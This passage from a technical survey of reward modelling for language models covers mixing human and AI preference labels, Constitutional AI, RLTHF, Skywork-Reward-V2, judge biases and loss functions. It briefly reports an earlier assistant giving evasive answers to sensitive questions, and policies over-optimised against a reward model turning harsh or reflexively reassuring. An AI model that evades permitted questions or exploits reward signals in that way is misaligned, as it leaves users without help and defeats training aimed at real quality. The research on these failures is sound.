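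The team also trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. People preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment. The difference was not statistically significant, and simply pooling the labels brought no benefit. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats a large set of AI labels as a distorted version of human preferences and uses a smaller set of human labels to correct the distortion. Policies trained this way did better than policies trained on a plain mixture.

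Most published pipelines avoid a plain mixture in a different way, by giving people and judges different work.

### Dividing the work by subject: Constitutional AI

In the method described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), people judged which responses were more helpful and a language model judged which were less harmful. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often given evasive answers to sensitive questions because crowdworkers rewarded evasion, and the researchers wanted to fix this. They also wanted people to be able to read the training goals. Tens of thousands of private labels do not make those goals clear, so the researchers used a short list of principles, which they called a constitution.

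Training began with a supervised stage. A model trained only to be helpful responded to prompts meant to draw out harmful content. It then criticised its response in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, and did this four times in all. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten responses, along with ordinary helpful ones.

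The fine-tuned model next wrote two responses to each prompt. A separate language model, the judge, received the conversation, one principle and the two responses as options A and B. Under one of the 16 principles, the judge had to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic turned the judge's probabilities for the two options into a soft label. It drew a principle at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust than using the same principle throughout.

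One reward model was trained on both these 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so AI labels made up about 57% of the total. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF.

Soft labels worked much better than plain wins and losses. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options it gave an 80% chance were right about 80% of the time. When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, however, it usually named the better option in its reasoning, and the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1. The team corrected for this overconfidence by limiting labels to a fixed range. A range of 20–80% helped slightly, but they used 40–60% because it helped more. A label of 0.99 became 0.60, which lowered the reward model's target score gap from 4.6 to 0.4. Without the limit,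 the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The drawback is that labels of 0.65 and 0.99 both become 0.60.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, in open-ended conversations. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI labels were less harmful than those trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They were almost never evasive and usually explained why they objected to a request. Having the judge write out its reasoning made the policy slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful.

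Anthropic told the crowdworkers in this evaluation to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The human labels behind the rival models came from an earlier period, when crowdworkers had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage may therefore come from new criteria that human annotators could also have followed, so the result does not show that the judge understood harm better than people did.

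Too much training against the reward model produced new faults. Some policies became overly harsh or, in most replies to hostile prompts, reassured users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated responses, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same change would have required new instructions and a new round of annotation.

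### Bulk data first, human labels last

A second arrangement teaches a model most of what it needs with cheap data and saves human labels for the end. Lee and colleagues suggested, but did not test, training a policy with AI feedback first and then collecting human comparisons of its responses for a final round. People would then judge the kind of response the policy writes at that stage.

Two reward models follow the same order, though their first stage uses data without preference labels instead of AI labels. *GRAM* (2025) trains on unlabelled data and then on human preferences. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fine-tunes a pre-trained reward model on 150,000 examples in which annotators ranked three responses to a prompt. Many prompts came from public datasets with only two responses each. For these, the third came from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3,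 chosen at random to reduce the influence of any one source.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

AI judges label easy pairs well, so human effort is most useful on the pairs they get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, used a reward model to find those pairs without paying people to check everything.

GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. They then sort the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the labelled winner than the loser. A large gap means that the label fits a pattern found throughout the data, and such labels are usually right. A small or negative gap suggests a mistake. The researchers keep the labels with the largest gaps, reverse those with the most negative gaps, and have people label a batch of the doubtful pairs ranked just above the reversed ones. They train the next reward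 model on the top-ranked labels and the human labels, repeating each human label, usually four times, so that the AI labels do not outweigh it. They leave many pairs in the middle out of the early rounds because the labels on those pairs are little better than guesses.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, people labelled 6% of the pairs over several rounds, and the reward model's accuracy on test pairs reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o itself. On the Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs made little difference. Without the repetition and the exclusions, accuracy was about 76% on both datasets after five rounds of human labels.

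GPT-4o mini, a weaker judge, began 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on the dialogues and 5.6 points behind on the summaries. Once people had labelled 10% of the pairs, the difference was less than half a point on both.

Xu and colleagues then used the final reward model to label the full dataset and trained policies on those labels with DPO. The table shows the share of comparisons each policy won against the supervised model.

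| Source of the labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The method beat a fully human-labelled dataset, perhaps because it removed noisy labels. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the winners in this test, so the figures partly measure another language model's preferences. The accuracy figures also exceed the ceiling of about 84% implied by the usual disagreement between annotators, so the reference labels in this study must have been more consistent than usual. The savings could be smaller with typical annotators.

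During reinforcement learning, developers can also use a fast reward model for most comparisons and send the uncertain ones to a slower, more expensive LLM judge, as in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*.

### Letting human labels guide the judge: Skywork-Reward-V2

Human labels can also improve the AI judge's decisions if the prompt includes similar pairs that people have already labelled. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI, used this method on 40 million preference pairs, the largest published effort of its kind at the time. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

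The team gathered existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources instead of collecting new responses. Most of the pairs contain text written by language models and have labels of uncertain quality. Pooling such data does not work well. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9 on seven tests, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. A model trained only on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference averaged 68.2.

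The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models described each pair in advance: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good response needed, and how to judge it. Annotators used these notes to label a "gold" set. They could consult search engines and language models, and had to search for facts and have code run, but they made the final decision themselves. Judge models labelled a larger "silver" set. Each round then had three steps:

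1. A scalar reward model trained on the silver set, and the team tested it on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, the team retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool, taking more where the reward model had done badly. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, the number retrieved was 8 when $p \le 0.5$ and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, when $p > 0.5$. A wrong prediction thus brought in eight new pairs, a correct one at $p = 0.6$ brought in four, and one at $p = 0.9$ brought in one.
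3. Several judge models labelled the retrieved pairs. Their prompts included up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels. Each judge answered repeatedly, and the team combined the answers within each model and then across models.

The second stage applied the results to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The team trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs only, and used it alongside the best reward model from the first stage. The judges labelled a pair again, guided by gold examples as before, only if the best model's preference differed from the existing label. A pair kept its original label if that label matched the gold model's preference and that of either the best model or the judges. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that this filter kept.

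This left 26 million pairs in the final training set. Skywork released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 on the seven tests, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. An experimental version also trained on some of the 14 million rejected pairs, with their labels reversed, and reached 88.6. People agreed with 92% of the reversals in a sample.

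Liu and colleagues trained reward models on an early version of the data, containing 16 million pairs, to separate the effects of quantity and quality. The table shows average scores before the first round and after the eighth.

| Treatment of the pairs | Start | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by judges and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
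| The same, plus rejected pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs in the second stage did not raise the reward model's score above its starting point, while adding filtered pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, outscored the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

In the first round, filtering by judges alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people added 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled pairs improved on plain AI labelling by 0.9 points. In a separate test of the annotators' working conditions, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the notes from language models, and 3.2 when people could consult search engines and language models. Most of the benefit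 of human labels in this project thus depended on AI assistance.

Agreement with the gold labels follows the same pattern. Unaided AI judges matched the labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, people without AI tools on 81% and 76%, and AI judges guided by human labels and retrieved examples on 93% and 84%. The people who produced the gold labels had used language models, which may have raised the guided judges' figures.

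Fewer than 20 annotators did the human work over about nine months, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. They followed detailed guidelines for each pair and dropped any they could not decide. This made the labels consistent, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out minority preferences.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that Amazon later trained its open model against a Skywork reward. In an outside comparison in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), Skywork's scalar model had the highest average score across three reward model tests, at 90.3. But on pairs that depend on precise instructions, it scored 64.1%, while a judge using learned rubrics scored 81.9%.

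Other projects use human labels to guide a judge that supplies the reward directly. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tests two ways of doing so. One puts people's assessments of two reference responses into the judge's prompt, and the other trains the judge on such assessments so that the prompt no longer has to include them.

### Which judge errors reach the reward model

A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot learn to favour the first or second position. A labeller's position bias affects it only by causing errors in the labels. Skywork randomised the order of the responses instead of averaging over both orders. If PaLM 2 L had labelled pairs that way, its choice on 18% of them would have been effectively random. Such errors slow learning but do not skew it in a consistent direction.

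Biases toward features of the text are more serious, because those features are also in the reward model's input. AI judges and people both tend to favour long responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that an AI annotator told to prefer longer responses matched about 57% of the human choices in two large preference datasets. An AI judge that favours length would add to a bias that human labels already contain.

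*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests such biases with pairs of responses altered to differ in one feature, such as length, list-like structure, jargon or vagueness. The models' preferences conflicted with most people's in 39.4% of cases. The same features were unevenly distributed between winning and losing responses in the training data of widely used reward models, which suggests that the models learned the biases from the labels. Adding training pairs in which the biased response loses reduced the problem.

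Correcting a reward model's biases can have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. Length, formatting and confident wording tend to accompany quality, so a reward model that can no longer rely on one of them may rely more on another.

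Judges also tend to prefer their own responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) investigates response style and late-training data as possible causes. A company that uses the same model to write and judge responses may therefore train its reward model to prefer that model's style. Combining judges from several companies, as Skywork did, makes this less likely, but preferences that all the judges share will remain.

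Human-guided labels seem to have made Skywork's models less sensitive to style. On the RM-Bench pairs in which the worse response has the more impressive style, the company's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model was right 42.1% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the new 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The smallest new model was right only 54.8% of the time, so these labels did not remove the bias at every size.

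Another defence limits what the reward model can learn. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the reward depends on a response's scores on a written list of criteria, with weights fitted to preference labels. Developers can find a criterion such as flattery in the list and change its weight, or prevent the fitting process from turning a penalty into a bonus. The reward model is also less able to learn a bias that depends on information outside the list.

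### Do AI labels only copy the judge?

If an AI judge labels all the data, the reward model may be just a copy of that judge that is cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues describe training on AI labels as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs.

Several results suggest that AI judges need human guidance. Xu and colleagues ran their method for five rounds without any human labels, and accuracy went from GPT-4o's initial 74.7% to 75.7% on dialogues and from 78.8% to 75.2% on summaries. In the Skywork experiments, filtering without human guidance levelled off at 74 to 75 points, while the guided version kept improving. Liu and colleagues report no satisfactory results from fully automatic filtering. However, their judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and they could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale, so current judges may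 need less guidance.

A reward model trained on an AI judge's labels can be more accurate than the individual labels, because the judge's random errors partly cancel out over many pairs. Google's smallest judge agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, while a reward model trained on its labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so the improvement is uncertain. The largest judge agreed with people more often than its reward model did, at 78.0% compared with 74.2%.

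A policy can also improve by training on judgments from a model no larger than itself. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model to judge a policy of the same size, and people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time. With the largest judge, the figure was 71%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing two summaries may be easier than writing a good one, which would allow a model's judgments to improve its writing without knowledge from outside the model.

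Skywork's final reward models did more than copy the judges that helped label their data, but the labels also contained human information. The experimental 8-billion-parameter model averaged 88.6 on the seven tests, and the judges' combined verdict averaged 86.0. The model did better on tests of general preference and of resistance to being swayed by style. The judges did better on the two tests in which the better response is the correct one, scoring 89.6% to the model's 87.2% on one and 87.8% to 83.4% on the other.

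## The network and the loss function

To make a scalar reward model, developers usually start with a language model and replace only its last layer, whether the labels come from people or judge models. Published reports differ more on how to train the model, especially how the loss should treat a label such as "much better".

### The network

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token of the text. Its last layer turns each hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers swap that layer for one with a single output. If $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, the reward is

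$$r_\phi(x,y) = w\cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant that preference pairs do not determine.

These models read from left to right, so each hidden state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, and only the last can reflect the whole response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this design the most common, and Apple and NVIDIA both use it.

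The new reward layer is tiny compared with a language model's output layer. Apple's on-device language model has hidden states of 3,072 numbers and a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so its output layer has about 150 million weights. A reward layer on the same hidden states would have 3,072. Nearly everything a new reward model can detect in a text therefore comes from the language model it is built on.

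The design also takes little compute to run. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA paper, reports that producing a score takes as much compute as generating one token. A model that writes out a comparison first can need hundreds of tokens.

### The starting checkpoint

Developers must choose which checkpoint, a copy of a language model's weights saved during training, to use as the starting point for the reward model. Meta built its Llama 2 reward models from chat checkpoints, which had already been trained on dialogue. According to *Llama 2* (2023), this gives the reward model the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model with less knowledge might miss an invented fact and give it a high score. For Llama 3, Meta started from the pre-trained checkpoint instead, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports.

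OpenAI started the InstructGPT reward model from a version of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, mostly for historical reasons. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model. In NVIDIA's early tests, however, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B made a better reward model than either the pre-trained version or NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B. Wang and colleagues give no scores for these tests, so it is unclear from the public evidence which checkpoint is best.

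Some developers also add comparisons from the web, using people's votes on forum answers as cheap preference labels. Of the 2.9 million comparisons that Meta assembled for Llama 2, about 1.04 million came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 75,000 from a Stanford collection of forum responses. Meta relied on public data while its annotators were still producing comparisons, then mixed a sample of it with the company's own data rather than using it in a separate pre-training stage. Meta saw no harm from the mixture and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit, but the *Llama 2* paper does not compare scores with and without the public data.

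### How large the reward model should be

OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict labels better, but its training was less stable. It would also have required much more compute during reinforcement learning, because PPO needs a value function as well, and OpenAI initialized it from the reward model's weights. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model produced equally strong policies.

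Meta made its Llama 2 reward models the same size as its language models, up to 70 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more accurate when trained on the same amount of data. Accuracy was still rising when Meta had used all its labels, 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches.

Later results show that larger reward models are not always more accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on the same 130,000 preference pairs. Their average scores on three benchmarks were 64.6 with 7 billion parameters, 67.0 with 14 billion, 68.5 with 32 billion and 67.6 with 72 billion. The paper attributes the 32-billion-parameter model's lead over the largest model to its unusual strength before any reward training. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model also beat an older one with 70 billion because it had better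 data. A reward model can therefore be much smaller than the policy it trains, although a larger one usually helps when the data and model family stay the same.

### One pass over the data

OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA all stop training a Bradley–Terry reward model after one pass over the data, because further passes cause overfitting. OpenAI found that changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) by up to 50% made little difference, but a second pass quickly worsened predictions on new pairs. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, further passes drastically raised the loss on held-out pairs and lowered benchmark scores. Stopping after one pass is the best-supported choice in the published recipes, since all three companies found overfitting with different models and data.

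The form of the loss probably contributes to overfitting. Once the network has memorised a pair, it can keep reducing the plain loss by widening the gap between the two scores, even if the label was wrong. NVIDIA trained its regression models, which have a fixed target for each response, for two passes over the data.

Supervised fine-tuning tolerates far more repetition. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised models for 16 passes over the data. Their loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass, but people still preferred responses from models trained for longer.

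### Ranked sets as single batch elements

Overfitting can also occur within one pass, as OpenAI found when it shuffled the pairs from its rankings into one dataset. It solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, the unit whose loss the network processes at one time. For a prompt with $K$ ranked responses, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma(r_w-r_l),$$

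where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking, $w$ is the higher-ranked response and $l$ the lower-ranked one. Here $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs, 36 for nine responses and 6 for four. Dividing by it gives every prompt the same weight. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would count for six times as much as a prompt with four.

Suppose an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.0 and 0.5, so that B and C are in the wrong order. The comparison with A pushes B's score down by 0.27, and the comparison with C pushes it up by 0.62. In a shuffled dataset, these would be two separate updates on the same text. When all three pairs are in a single batch element, they combine into one upward push of 0.35, or 0.12 after division by the number of pairs.

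The grouping also saves compute, because a ranking of nine responses takes nine forward passes, whereas processing its 36 pairs separately would take 72. An OpenAI batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

Meta made reward model training more efficient for Llama 3 by placing a prompt and all its responses, in random order, in a single row of text. Some prompts had three responses because annotators had edited the preferred one to improve it, and the edited version ranked first. Using a single row only approximates scoring the responses separately, since a response's score may depend on the others in the row, but Meta found no loss of accuracy in its tests.

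Another option is to model the whole ranking at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats it as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best of $K$ responses, then the best of those left, and so on. If $r_k$ is the score of the response in position $k$, the probability of the ranking is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this kind.

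### Margins and soft labels

Many annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most developers keep only which response was preferred. Developers who use the strength have changed the loss in several ways. Below, $\Delta$ is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, so the plain loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$.

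Meta's Llama 2 loss subtracts a margin $m$ from the gap:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - m).$$

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. Meta tried a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better") and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators.

| Preference | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
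|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Margins helped most on the clearest pairs, but the average gain was only half a point. They also split the scores into a high cluster and a low one, and larger margins made the split sharper. Meta saw this as a possible problem for PPO, which can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement had shrunk as the preference data grew.

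Apple turns each level of preference into a soft label $p$ and uses the same loss as for a judge model's probabilities, $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. It chose $p$ itself, using 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". The loss is lowest when the gap $\Delta$ is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so the target gaps for the four levels are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

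The next table applies the losses to one pair in which the preferred response scores 1.0 higher than the other. The push is the rate at which the loss falls as this gap grows, so training widens the gap when the push is positive and narrows it when the push is negative. The soft label of 0.60 is weaker than any that Apple used.

| Loss | Value at a gap of 1.0 | Push on the gap | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
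| Plain | 0.313 | +0.27 | no limit |
| Margin of 1 | 0.693 | +0.50 | no limit |
| Margin of 3 | 2.127 | +0.88 | no limit |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.363 | +0.22 | 2.94 |
| Soft label of 0.60 | 0.713 | −0.13 | 0.41 |

A margin strengthens and prolongs the training pressure to widen the gap between two responses' scores, but it never narrows the gap. Even with a margin of 0, which Meta used for "negligibly better", the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A soft label sets a finite target for the gap, so training on a weak preference brings two scores closer together if they are too far apart. Under the plain loss, contradictory labels on similar pairs also limit the gaps if a large dataset contains enough of them.

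With a margin, developers can also no longer read $\sigma(\Delta)$ as the fitted chance of a win, because the probabilities of the two possible labels no longer add up to 1. With equal scores and a margin of 1, each label gets $\sigma(-1)=0.27$, for a total of 0.54. Soft labels keep $\sigma(\Delta)$ interpretable as that probability, but its accuracy depends on the chosen targets. Apple's target of 0.65 for "negligibly better" may be too high. Meta's reward models matched annotators on only about 55% of such pairs, which suggests that these labels are close to random, though the reward models could also be inaccurate.

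Apple found that soft labels worked better than a margin loss but published no figures for the comparison.

### Attribute grades as regularisers

Apple used the four grades its annotators gave each response as a regulariser, an extra loss term that discourages a network from fitting its main task in ways that do not generalise.

Apple's reward model has five output layers, or heads, attached to the last hidden state. A linear head produces the reward. Each of the other four is a small network that predicts one of the grades, which have three levels. For truthfulness, for instance, the levels are a major issue, a minor issue and no issue, while verbosity can be too long, too short or right. The full loss is

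$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{grades}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}}$ is the soft-label loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{grades}}$ adds up the errors in predicting the four grades of both responses, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

All five heads take the same hidden state as input. To predict the grades, the network has to represent whether a response is truthful or follows its instructions, and the reward head can then use that information. A preference label alone shows only which response was preferred, so the network might learn to predict the preference from length or formatting. During reinforcement learning, Apple uses only the reward head's output. Apple again gave no figures for the gain in accuracy.

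### Regression and the scaled loss

Regression uses ratings directly and needs no pairs. The network learns to predict the rating $z$ that annotators gave a response, and the loss is the squared error $(r_\phi(x,y)-z)^2$. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2, their scores should be near 4 and 2, so the gap between them should be near 2.

Regression and Bradley–Terry training had been hard to compare because they need different labels and public datasets usually contained only one kind. NVIDIA collected both for the same responses. Annotators rated each response in its HelpSteer2 dataset from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, then chose the better response in each pair and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues filtered out pairs on which annotators disagreed, leaving 6,766 pairs for training.

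They also introduced the *scaled Bradley–Terry loss*, which multiplies the plain loss by the strength of the preference:

$$-m\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad m = 1, 2 \text{ or } 3.$$

Scaling the loss by preference strength has the same effect as showing the network a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. For a pair of strength 3 that the network orders correctly by 1.0 point, the scaled loss is 0.940 and the loss with a margin of 3 is 2.127. If the network has the pair in the wrong order by 3 points, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. The scaled loss therefore concentrates training on serious mistakes and does less to widen the gap in pairs that the network already orders correctly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that it should also tolerate labelling errors better, since annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which have the smallest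 weight.

The table shows scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better response in 2,985 pairs.

| Loss | Starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss did about equally well when each started from the language model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters less than using all the information in the labels. The best result came from training with regression first and then with the scaled loss. Moving the weights further in the direction the second stage had changed them raised the score to 94.1. Training in the reverse order scored only 92.2. Bradley–Terry training had produced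 scores far outside the range of the ratings, so the regression stage began with very large errors.

Ratings and preferences contain partly different information. Annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. When NVIDIA derived preference pairs from the ratings and used them in the second stage, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone.

The differences between the losses are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. With this number of test pairs, each score has a sampling error of about half a point, although testing every model on the same pairs makes the comparisons somewhat more precise. NVIDIA also used RewardBench to choose the learning rate and final checkpoint for each loss, which tends to inflate all the scores. Data cleaning mattered as much as the choice of loss. Keeping the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement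 lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, the same as the plain loss with clean data.

The losses also made little difference when NVIDIA used the DPO equivalent of each to train a policy directly. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for its 2025 reward models, and Wang and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3. Skywork used the plain loss that year and relied on its 26 million pairs. Skywork may not have needed information about preference strength because it had more data, as Meta's experience with Llama 3 also suggests, but Skywork's and NVIDIA's data differed in many other ways. Published figures thus support at most a modest gain from modelling preference strength, mainly in smaller datasets. Apple prefers soft labels to margins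 based on its own unpublished comparison.

### Centring and scaling the scores

Regression scores use the fixed scale of the ratings, which in NVIDIA's data runs from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale. On RewardBench, the Bradley–Terry scores from NVIDIA's best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

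Centring the scores around 0, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, does not change which policy is best, but it can make training easier because PPO's value function does not have to learn a large offset before its estimates become useful.

For Llama 2, Meta also whitened the scores before reinforcement learning, which means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The division, unlike the subtraction, changes the best policy because it changes the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5, dividing them by 5 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ by 5. Without whitening, a margin that spread the scores out would weaken the penalty. Whitening corrects the overall spread but cannot remove the two clusters that Meta found.

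Some algorithms make centring unnecessary. Apple generates several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each one's reward the average reward of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, including its KL penalty, and $K$ is the number of responses. As in GRPO, a constant added to every score for the prompt cancels out. Unlike GRPO, Apple's method does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a small difference in reward stays small. Apple found this estimate crucial for stable training.

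Companies disagree about whether a Bradley–Terry score means anything on its own. Meta asked three annotators to rate each response on a seven-point scale and found that its reward models' average scores tracked the ratings well. It concluded that a single score could measure quality. NVIDIA argues that such scores are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, and it recommends regression models for filtering data with a fixed cut-off. Both can be right, since scores may follow quality on average and still be too high or too low for particular prompts.

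### Reward models that output a distribution

A single number cannot show how uncertain a reward model's score is, so some recent models estimate a probability for each possible score. Earlier examples include QRM, which uses quantile regression, and WildReward, a user-feedback model whose score is the expected value of a label from 1 to 4.

The ordinal probabilistic reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* keeps the language model's original output layer. Its prompt asks for a rating, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "9" and rescale them to add up to 1. The network learns from ordinary preference pairs. If $p_w(s)$ and $p_l(s)$ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected responses have rating $s$, the chance that the preferred one has the higher rating is

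$$P(w \text{ beats } l)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_w(s)\sum_{t<s}p_l(t),$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Suppose the preferred response has a rating of 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the rejected one has a rating of 6 or 7 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The preferred response wins with probability $0.5\times0.6 + 0.3\times1 = 0.60$, loses with probability 0.08 and ties with probability 0.32. The loss is 0.51. Ties do not count as wins, so training pushes the two distributions apart, towards 9 and 1. Training again has no finite target for the gap between the scores, but the scale limits the gap.

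The continuous version of this approach reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when every response's quality follows a Gumbel distribution of the same shape and only the position differs between responses. The newer model can also represent wide or two-peaked distributions, which might arise when annotators disagree.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling still require a single number, so the researchers use the distribution's average rating, 7.1 and 6.4 in the example. Using the most likely rating instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points because it produced so many ties.

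With the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the standard Bradley–Terry loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower than the new loss across the benchmarks. Adding a margin to the standard loss closed most of that gap. In a separate role-play test of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on role-play and general data, the standard loss scored 66.3, the margin loss 67.9 and the ordinal model 68.1.

The ordinal model reached 70.2 when the researchers added labels that marked each response as good, normal or bad. These labels guide the probabilities towards ratings of 7–9 for good responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 1–3 for bad ones. Results were mixed on general data, where the labels came from AI annotation with simple manual corrections. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1 to 67.3 on a test of correctness but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench.

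The quality labels made the model's confidence more reliable. Calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was 26.7% for the underlying Qwen model, 10.6% for the ordinal model and 5.2% with the quality labels. Averaging the distribution into a single reward discards most of this information about confidence. A response equally likely to deserve a 2 or an 8 gets a reward of 5, the same as a response that certainly deserves a 5.

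## Combining several goals into one score

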